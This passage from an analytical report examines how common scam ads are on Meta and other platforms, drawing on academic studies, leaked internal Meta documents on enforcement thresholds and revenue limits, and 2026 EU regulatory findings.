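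The consumer groups decided which ads were fraudulent, and the platforms disagreed about a third of them. The published counts don't show who was right. The Google sample is too small for a reliable comparison, and the groups chose the ads themselves, so the percentages may not apply to scam ads in general. According to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*, Google replied that it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run, and Meta that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year. Both figures cover ads the companies found, whereas BEUC tested ads they had missed.

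Reports can have much larger effects when they come from trusted flaggers, which are approved organizations whose reports get priority under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) says that Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025 after reports from one trusted flagger, Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that analyzes disinformation. The group extrapolates that those pages had run 5.9 million ads, or about 225 each, and its count includes illegal gambling as well as fraud. Even so, reporting a page apparently accomplishes far more than reporting a single ad.

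### What 132 Facebook users saw

A test purchase can show that a scam ad gets through, but not who would normally see one. Ali and colleagues gathered evidence on who sees such ads through a panel that ran from November 2021 to September 2022 and paid participants up to $60 each. A browser extension saved each ad along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had targeted it.

The researchers enrolled 184 people in the US and kept the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads each. They collected 88,509 different ads, drew a random sample for each participant every month, and classified 32,587 of the ads by hand. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, the coders visited the advertiser's website, looked at its Facebook page and read customer reviews. This is slow but more thorough than the automated methods most of the larger studies use.

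They judged 542 ads, or 1.8%, to be deceptive. Their definition includes misleading claims and predatory business practices, so the share of outright scams was probably lower. But a convincing fake shop with good reviews would have passed as an ordinary business.

Every month the researchers also asked participants what they thought of some of the ads they had seen. Participants disliked 49% of the deceptive ads, compared with 29% of neutral ones. So people do notice something wrong with deceptive ads, but even when asked directly, they didn't object to about half of them. Presumably fewer people would hide or report an ad than say they dislike it, so much of this dislike never lowers the ad's quality score.

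80% of all deceptive impressions went to 36 participants, compared with 60 participants for the same share of neutral impressions. Some of the difference is chance, because a few hundred rare ads will fall unevenly among 132 people even if the platform shows them at random. The rest could come from targeting or delivery.

The share of deceptive ads was 1.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger participants, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 2 points. The estimated baseline was 0.8%, so the share more than doubled. Older participants also saw more clickbait.

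Advertisers caused part of this by including older people in the audience for deceptive ads more often than for neutral ones. To separate out the platform's contribution, the researchers looked only at ads whose advertisers had kept the default audience of all US adults, about 267 million users. Any age difference in exposure to these ads must arise after targeting. The researchers calculated what share of these ads was problematic for each participant, then compared the shares across demographic groups.

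Older participants still saw a larger share of problematic ads among untargeted ads. The gap was 7.7 percentage points, and clickbait accounted for more than half of it. For deceptive ads alone, the gap was again 1.1 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the same analysis, the deceptive share was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants than for others, but the panel had only 16 Hispanic participants. The researchers also did not correct for making 36 such comparisons. Six were significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance.

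This is reasonable evidence that Facebook's delivery system showed more clickbait to older people without any instruction from advertisers. The evidence on fraud is weaker. We also don't know why older people were shown more clickbait. The system may have predicted that they were more likely to click, or honest advertisers may have paid more to reach younger people, leaving the cheaper impressions to other advertisers. The researchers collected ads and opinions about ads, not clicks or budgets, so they couldn't test these explanations or the feedback loop in which one click leads to more scams.

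The panel excluded phones, and two-thirds of its members belonged to the younger group, so the findings about age are based on only 44 older people. The last participant finished more than a year before Meta released its text generation tool, so the study describes ad delivery before generative AI. Repeating it today would help show whether anything has changed.

Researchers could get firmer evidence about delivery by buying pairs of harmless ads with the same targeting and budget, wording one ad in each pair like a typical scam, and comparing the ages of the people who saw each ad. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* recommends test ads for a similar purpose. Under Meta's settlement over housing ads, a reviewer that Meta pays checks figures that Meta supplies every four months. The reviewer doesn't buy ads, so it can do little to confirm that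 the figures are accurate.

### How common scam ads are

The largest published count comes from Gen, which sells Norton antivirus software. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) collected 14.57 million ads with English text that Meta had shown in the EU and UK over 23 days. They classified 4.51 million of these, or 31%, as leading to a scam, phishing or malware.

However, those ads received only 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions in the sample, or 2.8%. The 2.8% figure is the relevant one for someone scrolling through Facebook. Scam ads averaged about 67 impressions each in these regions, and other ads averaged about 1,040.

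Gen counted an ad as a scam if its link led to infrastructure that Gen's own software associated with fraud or other threats. The published account gives no error rate and doesn't mention a sample checked by people. Errors could be large, because misjudging a website that many ads link to would mislabel all of those ads. Ten advertisers placed 56% of the ads that Gen labeled as scams. If Gen were wrong about all ten, the share of scam ads would fall from 31% to about 14%, though their share of impressions would fall only from 2.8% to 2.3%. Gen's method also misses some scams, because scammers often show a harmless page to anyone who looks like an investigator. Gen sells protection against these threats, so it has an interest in reporting an alarming number. *Meta scam ads*, published by Gen's Norton brand, acknowledges that the data describe Europe and not the US.

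The Independent's *95 billion scam adverts shown to Britons on social media last year* reports an even more alarming estimate, which Juniper Research produced for Revolut, a banking app. It covers several platforms in 2025 and implies that about one ad in ten was a scam. Revolut also has an interest here, because British banks must refund many fraud victims and would like the platforms to share the cost. Scaling Gen's British impressions up to a full year gives about 2.5 billion, less than 3% of Juniper's 95 billion. The two numbers should differ, because Gen covered only Meta and only the ads it managed to collect, but a gap this wide suggests that at least one of them is badly wrong.

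Fraud also occurs outside social media. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, studied ads that lead to advertorials, which are sales pages dressed up as news articles. Their software visited 450 news websites from two locations in the EU and one in the US, and collected 186,000 ad links over five months. It labeled an advertorial "problematic" only if the page had the typical structure and outside security services also gave reasons to distrust its domain. More than 10,000 ads met both conditions, on 193 news sites, including some of the most reputable. Requiring both signals should reduce false alarms, but a problematic advertorial may still sell a real product, such as an overpriced pillow. The software also had no shopping history, so the study can't show which ads a person would have seen with personalized delivery.

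Some categories of ad are much worse than average. In 2022, Which? labeled 1,064 ads from Meta's ad library by hand and found that 484 were for investments. Of these, 89 had at least three serious warning signs, such as a claim that returns were guaranteed. Warning signs do not prove fraud, but Meta had approved all of these ads.

| Source | Ads examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
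| Ali and colleagues | 32,587 ads seen by 132 US desktop users | Scams and misleading claims, judged by people | 1.8% of ads |
| Corrons and colleagues | 14.57 million Meta ads in the EU and UK | Links that Gen's software considers dangerous | 31% of ads, 2.8% of impressions |
| Papadogiannakis and colleagues | 186,000 ad links on news sites | Fake articles on suspicious domains | About 5% of links |
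| The Independent, reporting Juniper's estimate | UK social media ads in 2025 | Scam ads, as estimated by Juniper | About 10% of ads seen |
| Which? | 484 investment ads in Meta's library | Three or more serious warning signs | 18% of ads |

Probably a few percent of the ads an ordinary Facebook user sees are deceptive. This is a best guess based mainly on the first two rows, which show similar figures obtained by very different methods, though for different years, countries and kinds of deception.

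### Searching the ad library for particular scams

Other investigators have searched for known scams without trying to estimate their share of all ads. The most detailed study of this kind is *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), written for Austria's regulator. The researchers compiled phrases typical of eight kinds of scam, such as "Double your assets on the stock exchange", and looked for them in ads that ran between September and November 2025. After removing duplicates and ads from obviously legitimate companies, they had 634,041 ads.

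About 71% of these were for online gambling, and another 83,216 ads were for fake investments. The study deliberately includes offers that are misleading but not clearly criminal. It describes the total as a lower bound, since its method would miss any scam ad that contained none of its phrases. It also acknowledges that manual screening may have wrongly included some ads and wrongly excluded others. Together the ads reached about 123 million accounts in Austria, which has about nine million people. That total counts an account again for every ad it saw.

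Meta had already removed 62% of the ads by the time the researchers collected them, and most scam ads ran for only hours or days. Ads for subscription traps, such as IQ tests that quietly sign people up for regular payments, ran for longer, and Meta had removed only 4.5% of them. Each reached about 5,800 accounts in the EU on average, compared with about 1,600 for the whole sample, a difference the researchers attribute to the longer run times. How much an ad benefits from optimization may therefore depend on whether it runs long enough.

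These advertisers mostly let Meta choose the audience. They did not target by gender in 93% of the ads and kept the standard age range in 64%. Ads for dubious food supplements still reached mainly older people, and fake job ads reached mainly people of working age. This is consistent with Meta's delivery system showing the ads to likely victims, but the study did not compare them with honest ads for supplements or jobs, which would probably reach similar people.

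In the US, scammers themselves often chose to target older people. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* examined the biggest spenders among Meta's political advertisers in the spring and early summer of 2025. Meta publishes how much these advertisers spend, but not how much ordinary advertisers spend. The watchdog identified 63 scam advertisers that had together spent $49 million on more than 150,600 ads. Many used deepfakes of politicians such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders to offer nonexistent government payments, and some targeted people over 65.

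An advertiser counted as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, including complaints from victims, tactics that US regulators warn about, and a record of ads that Meta had removed for deceptive practices. All 63 had ads removed within the previous year, partly because such removals counted toward inclusion. It is more telling that 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025, and that six had spent over $1 million each before Meta disabled or deleted their accounts. The sample covers only large political advertisers, so the findings cannot be generalized to all scams, and not every ad from a listed advertiser was necessarily a scam. Meta declined to comment to the watchdog but told *The New York Times* that it enforced its rules vigorously and that scammers keep changing their tactics.

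Meta requires political advertisers in the US to prove their identity, so these advertisers had supposedly passed extra checks. ProPublica and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had earlier investigated deceptive political ads and found that many of the organizations named as paying for the ads did not exist.

Searches of other platforms have also found scams. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organization, traced Christmas shopping scams to 37 advertisers on TikTok and Instagram that had run over 1.2 million ads in total, though it didn't check every ad. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council collected 350,549 Facebook ads for dubious health products from 2023 to 2026, but only 2,073 Google ads. The Facebook ads had a total reach of almost 878 million in the EU. Scammers may prefer Facebook, or its ad library may be easier to search.

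Gaps in ad libraries affect all of these counts. Auer and colleagues found nearly 2,300 ads for one fake boutique and later couldn't find any of them, although EU law requires platforms to keep records for a year. They also searched for other ads they knew of, using words from those ads, and couldn't find them. Meta staff have also deleted scam ads that turn up in the searches regulators tend to run, according to internal documents Horwitz obtained.

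### Copies and hidden variants

Investigators mostly found repetition in scam ads, rather than the great variety of text we might expect if generative AI were behind their volume. Corrons and colleagues repeatedly saw the same domains and almost identical wording in supposedly unrelated campaigns, and when Meta removed one ad, others like it often kept running. The Tech Transparency Project found an advertiser that had run 59 identical versions of an ad for a fictitious Medicare spending card. Meta removed more than three-quarters of them, and the advertiser posted a new batch the next month.

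A fraudster has little need for AI to reword an ad if the platform accepts exact copies. Many of the fake videos did require AI, but the large number of ads came from copying.

The scam ads averaged only 67 impressions each, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the amplification argument, in which optimization gives each deceptive ad an unusually large audience. But a few ads could have been very successful while thousands were hardly seen, which is the pattern heavy testing would produce. Checking this would require the number of impressions for each ad and, ideally, what each advertiser paid. Quick removals would also lower the average.

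Auer and colleagues report that scammers also use variant-testing software to hide fraud, often uploading a fraudulent version of an ad among harmless ones so that a person who opens the ad library sees an innocent picture first. If Meta shifts the budget toward the version with the most clicks, it could move the money to the fraudulent one. Outsiders can't check how often this happens because the library reports an ad's reach as a single total for all versions, and in several cases it showed only one version even though others existed.

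## Meta's internal documents on scam advertising

Outside researchers have to estimate the number of scam ads from samples and can rarely see what advertisers paid. Meta's staff have far better data. Some of their estimates became public in November and December 2025, when Reuters published a series of stories about internal Meta documents. Horwitz wrote most of the series, and Tham worked with him on the one about China. According to PPC Land, the documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions.

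Meta spokesperson Andy Stone responded that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." The table lists the main claims, with Meta's specific reply where Reuters published one.

| Date of document | Claim | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true number was lower |
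| December 2024 | Users see about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud | No specific reply |
| Late 2024 | This higher-risk category brings in about $7 billion a year | No specific reply |
| Not given | People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them | No specific reply |
| Not given | Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud | No specific reply |
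| 2024 | Meta blocks a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud | No specific reply |
| November 2024 | Leaders decided to vet advertisers more strictly only when regulators were about to act | This is not company policy |
| February 2025 | The team that vets suspicious advertisers may not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

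### Revenue, impressions and repeat exposure

The 10.1% figure is the best known and the one Meta disputes most directly. It covers illegal gambling and other banned products as well as fraud. Stone said it also included "many" legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected number. Meta also told Platformer, which published *Meta has a scam problem*, that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, which could mean 9% or 1%.

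Meta's executives used the estimate, however rough, to set targets. After presenting a plan to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. At Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 5.8% would be about $9.5 billion a year.

The $7 billion figure, about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue, is more useful here because it covers only ads with clear signs of fraud. Corrons and colleagues attributed 2.8% of impressions in their European sample to scam ads, and Ali and colleagues judged 1.8% of the ads their US panel saw to be deceptive. The three percentages measure different things, but they all suggest a share of a few percent.

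Dividing $7 billion a year by 15 billion ads a day gives an average price of about $1.28 per thousand impressions. At that price, a fraudster could test ten ad variants on 7,700 impressions each for about $100, enough to tell a click-through rate of 1.5% from one of 1.0%. This average is crude, and impressions in rich countries surely cost more, but it is far below the 10 cents per impression in the earlier auction examples. When impressions are this cheap, writing the variants makes up more of the cost of a test, so a tool that writes them for free is worth more to a fraudster.

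The claim that clicking on a scam ad leads to more of them is the documents' most direct support for the feedback loop described earlier. Staff attributed the effect to Meta's personalization system, which tries to match ads to a user's interests. They were in a position to check this, but Reuters doesn't report how many more scam ads users see after a click.

Some later accounts go further than Reuters did. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, an October 2026 press release from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, attributes to Reuters the claim that Meta knows which users are most vulnerable and uses this knowledge to help advertisers reach them. Horwitz describes a less deliberate process. If the system treats a click on a scam ad as a sign of interest, it will show that person more scams even if nobody at Meta has tried to identify vulnerable people.

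### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimate reaches 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. A likely scammer below that level can continue advertising but has to pay more to win ad auctions.

The threshold implies something about how Meta weighs its two possible mistakes. Let W be the cost to the company of banning an honest advertiser, M the cost of leaving a fraudster in place, and p the probability of fraud. Banning the advertiser has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Banning is cheaper when:

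**p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ M**

At a probability of 0.95, the left side is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A company that minimizes expected loss and starts banning at exactly that probability therefore treats a wrongful ban as 19 times worse than a missed fraudster. For example, if 100 advertisers each have a 90% probability of fraud, banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and hurt about 10 honest businesses. If each missed fraudster counts as a loss of 1 and each wrongful ban as a loss of 19, the expected loss is 190 from banning them all and 90 from doing nothing, so the company would leave all 100 in place.

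This derivation assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers at the threshold are fraudsters, the implied ratio is 4. It also assumes that W and M are the same for every advertiser and that the company must either ban an advertiser or do nothing. Penalty bids are a third option. If they prevent half of the harm without harming honest advertisers, a ban prevents only the other half, and the ratio falls to 9.5. Meta may also never have done such a calculation, since people often choose 95% as a confidence level out of habit.

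The costs in the formula are the company's, but victims bear most of the loss from a missed fraudster. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest business $5,000 and a missed fraudster takes $50,000 from users (both figures are invented). A company that weighed the two losses equally would ban an advertiser once the probability of fraud reached about 9%. But Meta collects revenue from the fraudster's ads, and in Hua and Spier's model a platform in that position has no reason to screen unless it is liable for the harm.

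### Strikes and revenue limits

Small advertisers could be flagged for financial fraud seven times and keep advertising. Other documents indicate that Meta let some of its bigger customers, which it called "High Value Accounts", keep advertising even after 500 strikes.

The limit matters because a fraudster can keep submitting ads until one gets through. If review catches 90% of deceptive ads, as in the earlier example, and closes the account at the first detection, the fraudster gets an average of 0.1 ads through before losing the account. The average rises to 0.9 ads with a limit of eight detections and to 56 with a limit of 500.

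An honest company that runs 50,000 ads will collect 500 strikes if Meta's software wrongly flags 1% of them. This would justify a limit based on the share of an advertiser's ads that are flagged, but not extra leeway for high spending, which doesn't guarantee honesty. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

One Meta employee tried to draw attention to the worst offenders by circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took those two down after Reuters asked about them.

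The 0.15% revenue limit applied in the first half of 2025, when Meta earned about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails", and noted that the limit included revenue lost when Meta blocked harmless ads by mistake. In a November 2024 document, staff had estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, so the limit was about 4% of that revenue.

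However, Meta loses only part of a scam ad's revenue when it removes the ad, because another advertiser buys the impression. In the earlier auction example, removing the scammer cut the platform's revenue from 10 cents to 6 cents. If the limit referred to net losses and the same proportion held, the team could have removed about $340 million worth of ads, or nearly 10% of the higher-risk total. Reuters doesn't report whether the limit referred to gross or net losses.

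The limit is also hard to reconcile with Meta's target, which required cutting banned ads by 2.8% of revenue during 2025. Stone may be right that the limit wasn't strict, or it may have covered only one team's work. Either way, staff evidently had to consider revenue when they decided which fraudsters to remove.

Meta also weighed that revenue against fines. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, and the November 2024 document described six months of revenue from the higher-risk ads as almost certainly larger than the cost of any settlement. In another analysis, staff calculated that laws making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Hua and Spier's model predicts that a platform would respond much more strongly to this liability than to the fines. Meta still gave scams the highest possible score in its 2025 ranking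 of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

### Scams that broke no written rule

In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. A Meta presentation described the rest as breaking "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta did not act on offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, or job ads from entities posing as major technology companies.

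A lower ban threshold would not have caught most of these cases. If Meta trains its software to recognize violations of its written rules, even perfect software would have passed 112 of the 146 examples. The police chose the examples, so the 23% violation rate may not apply to scams in general. But the result suggests that internal estimates counting only violations could miss a lot of fraud, even if Meta is right that its 10.1% estimate included legitimate ads.

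Staff found a similar gap in April 2025, after an account impersonating Canada's prime minister ran $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one employee wrote. Stone said Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

This gap is surprising because Meta had prioritized impersonation. In 2022 the company classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, partly because such impersonation upset public figures and advertisers. By the first half of 2023, it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said Meta has since substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads.

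### The crackdown in China

Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers, who buy ads aimed at people in other countries, grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. According to the documents, Meta staff calculated that about 19% of the 2024 revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They believed that roughly a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms came from China.

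Many of the ads ran on agency accounts controlled by Meta's large Chinese partners, like the accounts Horwitz rented for his test. Meta paid the partners a commission of about 10% and protected the accounts from immediate removal, a practice it called "mistake prevention". Human review of a flagged ad could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay let scammers succeed "by gaining massive impressions". The delay would also give Meta's system time to learn who responds to the ad. One partner, Yinolink, promised clients an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents.

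Meta set up a special team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 the share of China revenue from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work "As a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. It then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

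Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, quotes him as saying Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" worldwide, "not just from specific markets". In a February 2025 document, however, managers had dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was because Meta was concentrating on the most serious risks to users everywhere.

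There was no comparison group, and Meta changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the rebound came from losing the team rather than admitting new agencies. The new agencies certainly contributed, since Meta found that half of the $240 million a year in ads from newly verified resellers broke its rules. Stone said Meta stopped verifying new resellers again in late 2024. Even so, a fall by half followed by a rebound within about a year is good evidence that enforcement has a large effect on the amount of banned advertising. Meta's text generation tool had been available since November 2023, so banned ads could decline sharply even when advertisers had generative tools.

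The crackdown was expensive compared with the limit Meta later set. Ten percentage points of China revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of the company's total, which is about seven times the 0.15% limit. Other advertisers would have replaced some of that money.

Staff considered a much smaller step in May 2025. They had found 800 Chinese accounts that generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. Protected accounts made up more than 75% of that spending. When one staffer asked whether Meta would punish the partners who controlled them, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month and wanted to check first that colleagues working on ad growth had no objection. It expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. Stone said these numbers weren't final and Meta removed many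 dozens of accounts.

Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive whom Lazarus interviewed, suggested a simpler policy of measuring how often each partner's ads break the rules and dropping the worst partners. Early in 2025 Meta had begun paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, but many agencies apparently didn't change their behavior.

Meta's staff also noticed that scam rates fall worldwide during Golden Week, the October holiday when hundreds of millions of Chinese people travel. If software ran these campaigns on its own, a holiday would presumably make less difference. This fits the accounts of scam workers who used AI every day but had not handed the whole job to it.

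### How far to trust the documents

These documents are more credible than a press release because Meta's staff wrote them for colleagues, with access to data that no outsider has, and some of what they wrote is plainly against the company's interest. But employees have their own reasons to exaggerate. A safety team that wants a larger budget benefits from a high estimate of fraud, and a lobbyist benefits from telling colleagues that a regulator has backed down.

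Someone also chose which documents to give to Reuters, and Reuters chose which passages to publish, so readers see striking figures and short quotations but seldom learn how Meta calculated the figures. We don't know, for example, how Meta decides that an ad shows clear signs of fraud, or how it tested the accuracy of its 95% predictions. Meta could resolve part of the dispute by publishing its corrected estimate and the method behind it.

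Meta's replies are selective as well. Stone pointed to a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, objected that reports can also fall because people give up reporting. An internal document from 2023 lends this some support. Staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Its goal was to dismiss no more than 75%. The reports concerned messages, not ads, but users who got no response to one kind of report may well have stopped filing the other.

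Nearly all of this evidence comes from Meta, and leaks from Google or TikTok might look just as bad. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded, "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." The document doesn't explain why, and fraudsters' opinions are a weak basis for comparing two companies. Platformer points out that no platform publishes how common scams are on its services, so a proper comparison isn't possible.

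The published excerpts contain almost nothing about generative ad tools. They don't give the share of scam ads that used Advantage+, or compare those ads' click-through rates with those of ads written by people. The documents support the amplification argument's claims about delivery and weak enforcement, but they don't show whether automatically writing and testing ad variants makes the fraud worse.

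### Disclosures and policy changes in 2026

In February 2026, Reuters' reporting prompted the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, to ask Zuckerberg how many people at Meta work on preventing scams and how often the company has responded to users' complaints each year since 2020. The caucus requested written answers by March 4.

That month Meta (2026) announced that it would expand advertiser verification so that verified advertisers bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop". Meta told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it wasn't aiming for 100% because verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

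This is a substantial change for a company that had resisted verifying all advertisers, partly because of the cost. But 10% of revenue is about as much as the disputed estimate for all scams and banned goods, so the effect depends heavily on whether Meta can tell an ice cream shop from a fraudster posing as one. The target is also based on revenue rather than the number of advertisers, so many disposable accounts that each spend a few hundred dollars could make up only a small part of the unverified 10%.

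On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission drew on Meta's answers to its questions, public evidence, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, so its case doesn't rest on the leaked documents alone.

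The Commission criticizes Meta for not properly assessing common scam tactics, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It also criticizes Meta for not adapting its defenses to fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. It finds that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. It doesn't report whether Meta's own generative tools contributed. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

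Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $9.9 billion, roughly ten times the maximum penalty Meta's staff had anticipated.

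## Published enforcement figures and official loss data

No platform publishes how common scams are on its service. People who argue that ad fraud is growing or shrinking therefore mainly cite the number of ads platforms remove and the amount of money victims report losing, though neither figure was designed to measure changes in ad fraud.

### What platforms count

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* has the most detail. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives two figures for scam ads. TikTok's totals, as IT-Online reports them, cover all types of videos.

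| Platform and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed | Violations of any ad policy |
| Google, 2025 | 602 million ads removed, 4 million accounts suspended | Violations "most closely associated with scams" |
| Meta, 2025 | 159 million ads removed | Scam ads, 92% of them removed before anyone reported them |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | 184 million videos removed | Videos that broke any community rule, about 0.5% of uploads |

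Scams make up about 7% of Google's headline total. Many of the other ads broke rules on matters such as personalization, trademarks or alcohol. According to PPC Land, the scam category covers fraudulent financial offers, fake goods and impersonation of brands. Google's report has no separate figure for impersonation in 2025. For 2024, Google said it had permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over AI-generated ads impersonating public figures, and that reports of such ads had fallen by 90%.

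Google's totals for suspended accounts and blocked ads moved in opposite directions in 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Suspended 200% More Advertisers (39.2M) & Removed 5.5 Billion Ads* (2025) reports that Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023 and 39.2 million in 2024. In 2025, suspensions fell by more than a third to 24.9 million, while blocked ads rose from 5.1 billion to 8.3 billion. According to Shopifreaks' *Google blocked a record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (2026), Google says this is because its AI now more often acts against a single ad instead of the whole account. Google also says this change cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. Fewer wrongful suspensions help honest advertisers, but a fraudster who loses one ad and keeps the account can try again with another variant.

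In *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), Meta had already cited 134 million removals for part of 2025 and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. That is consistent with the 58% fall over 18 months that Stone cited, since both are declines of roughly 5% a month.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the average precision of its enforcement in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which suggests that about one removal in 12 was a mistake. If the same rate applied to scam ads, about 13 million of the 159 million removed would have been legitimate, though Meta's rate for ads may be quite different. TikTok removed 184 million videos and reinstated 8.8 million of them after further review. These figures cover all videos, so they can't be used as a count of scam ads, though TikTok's *Quarterly Safety Report* says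 the company has expanded its published data on ad enforcement.

### Why removals don't measure exposure

Suppose fraudsters submit 100 million scam ads in a year. The platform catches 60 million before they run, and the rest get 1,000 impressions each. The next year, the platform removes 90 million. The table shows three of the possible reasons for the increase.

| Situation | Ads submitted | Ads removed | Ads that run | Scam impressions |
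|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 60 million | 40 million | 40 billion |
| More fraud, same detection | 150 million | 90 million | 60 million | 60 billion |
| Same fraud, better detection | 100 million | 90 million | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Same budgets, more ad variants | 150 million | 90 million | 60 million | 40 billion |

Removals rise by half in every case, while exposure rises by half, falls by three-quarters or stays the same. Generative tools make the case in the last row more likely, because a fraudster who splits a fixed budget among more variants gives the platform more ads to remove without reaching more people. According to Shopifreaks, Google attributes its own increase partly to better detection and partly to scammers' use of generative AI, so several of these changes may be happening at once.

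A removal count also gives every ad the same weight, however many people saw it. Which? cites research by the firm Fenimore Harper on an investment scam that used deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 ads in a month, or about £84 per ad. At an assumed price of £5 per thousand impressions, each ad would have averaged about 17,000 impressions, compared with 67 for the scam ads in Gen's European sample.

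GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads before they reach the feed* (2026) points out that Meta's 92% figure is the share of removed ads that Meta acted on before a user reported them, and that these ads may already have been in people's feeds. Google makes a stronger claim, that it stopped more than 99% of the ads it blocked or removed before anyone saw them. But that percentage leaves out the bad ads Google missed. If Google missed as many as it caught, it would have stopped only about half of all bad ads before they ran.

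User reports at least come from people who saw an ad. Their number depends on two things:

**Reports = scam impressions × chance that a viewer reports the ad**

A 58% fall in reports means a 58% fall in scam impressions only if people are still as likely to report each one. If they are half as likely, impressions have fallen by only 16%. People may report less because they have given up on reporting, as Bellack suggested, or because the ads have become more convincing. The second possibility makes it harder to use reports to study generative AI, because a tool that made scams more believable could reduce complaints while increasing losses.

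Reporting can also be difficult. According to the European Commission, as reported by GeekRadar, people in the EU needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content. On November 30, 2026, the Commission bound Meta to its promise to cut this to two clicks within four months. Reports may therefore jump in spring 2027 even if the number of scam ads is falling.

Finally, the platform may remove the same fraudster's ads many times. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It also describes signs that Southeast Asian scam compounds under pressure are moving to new countries.

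### The figure that would help

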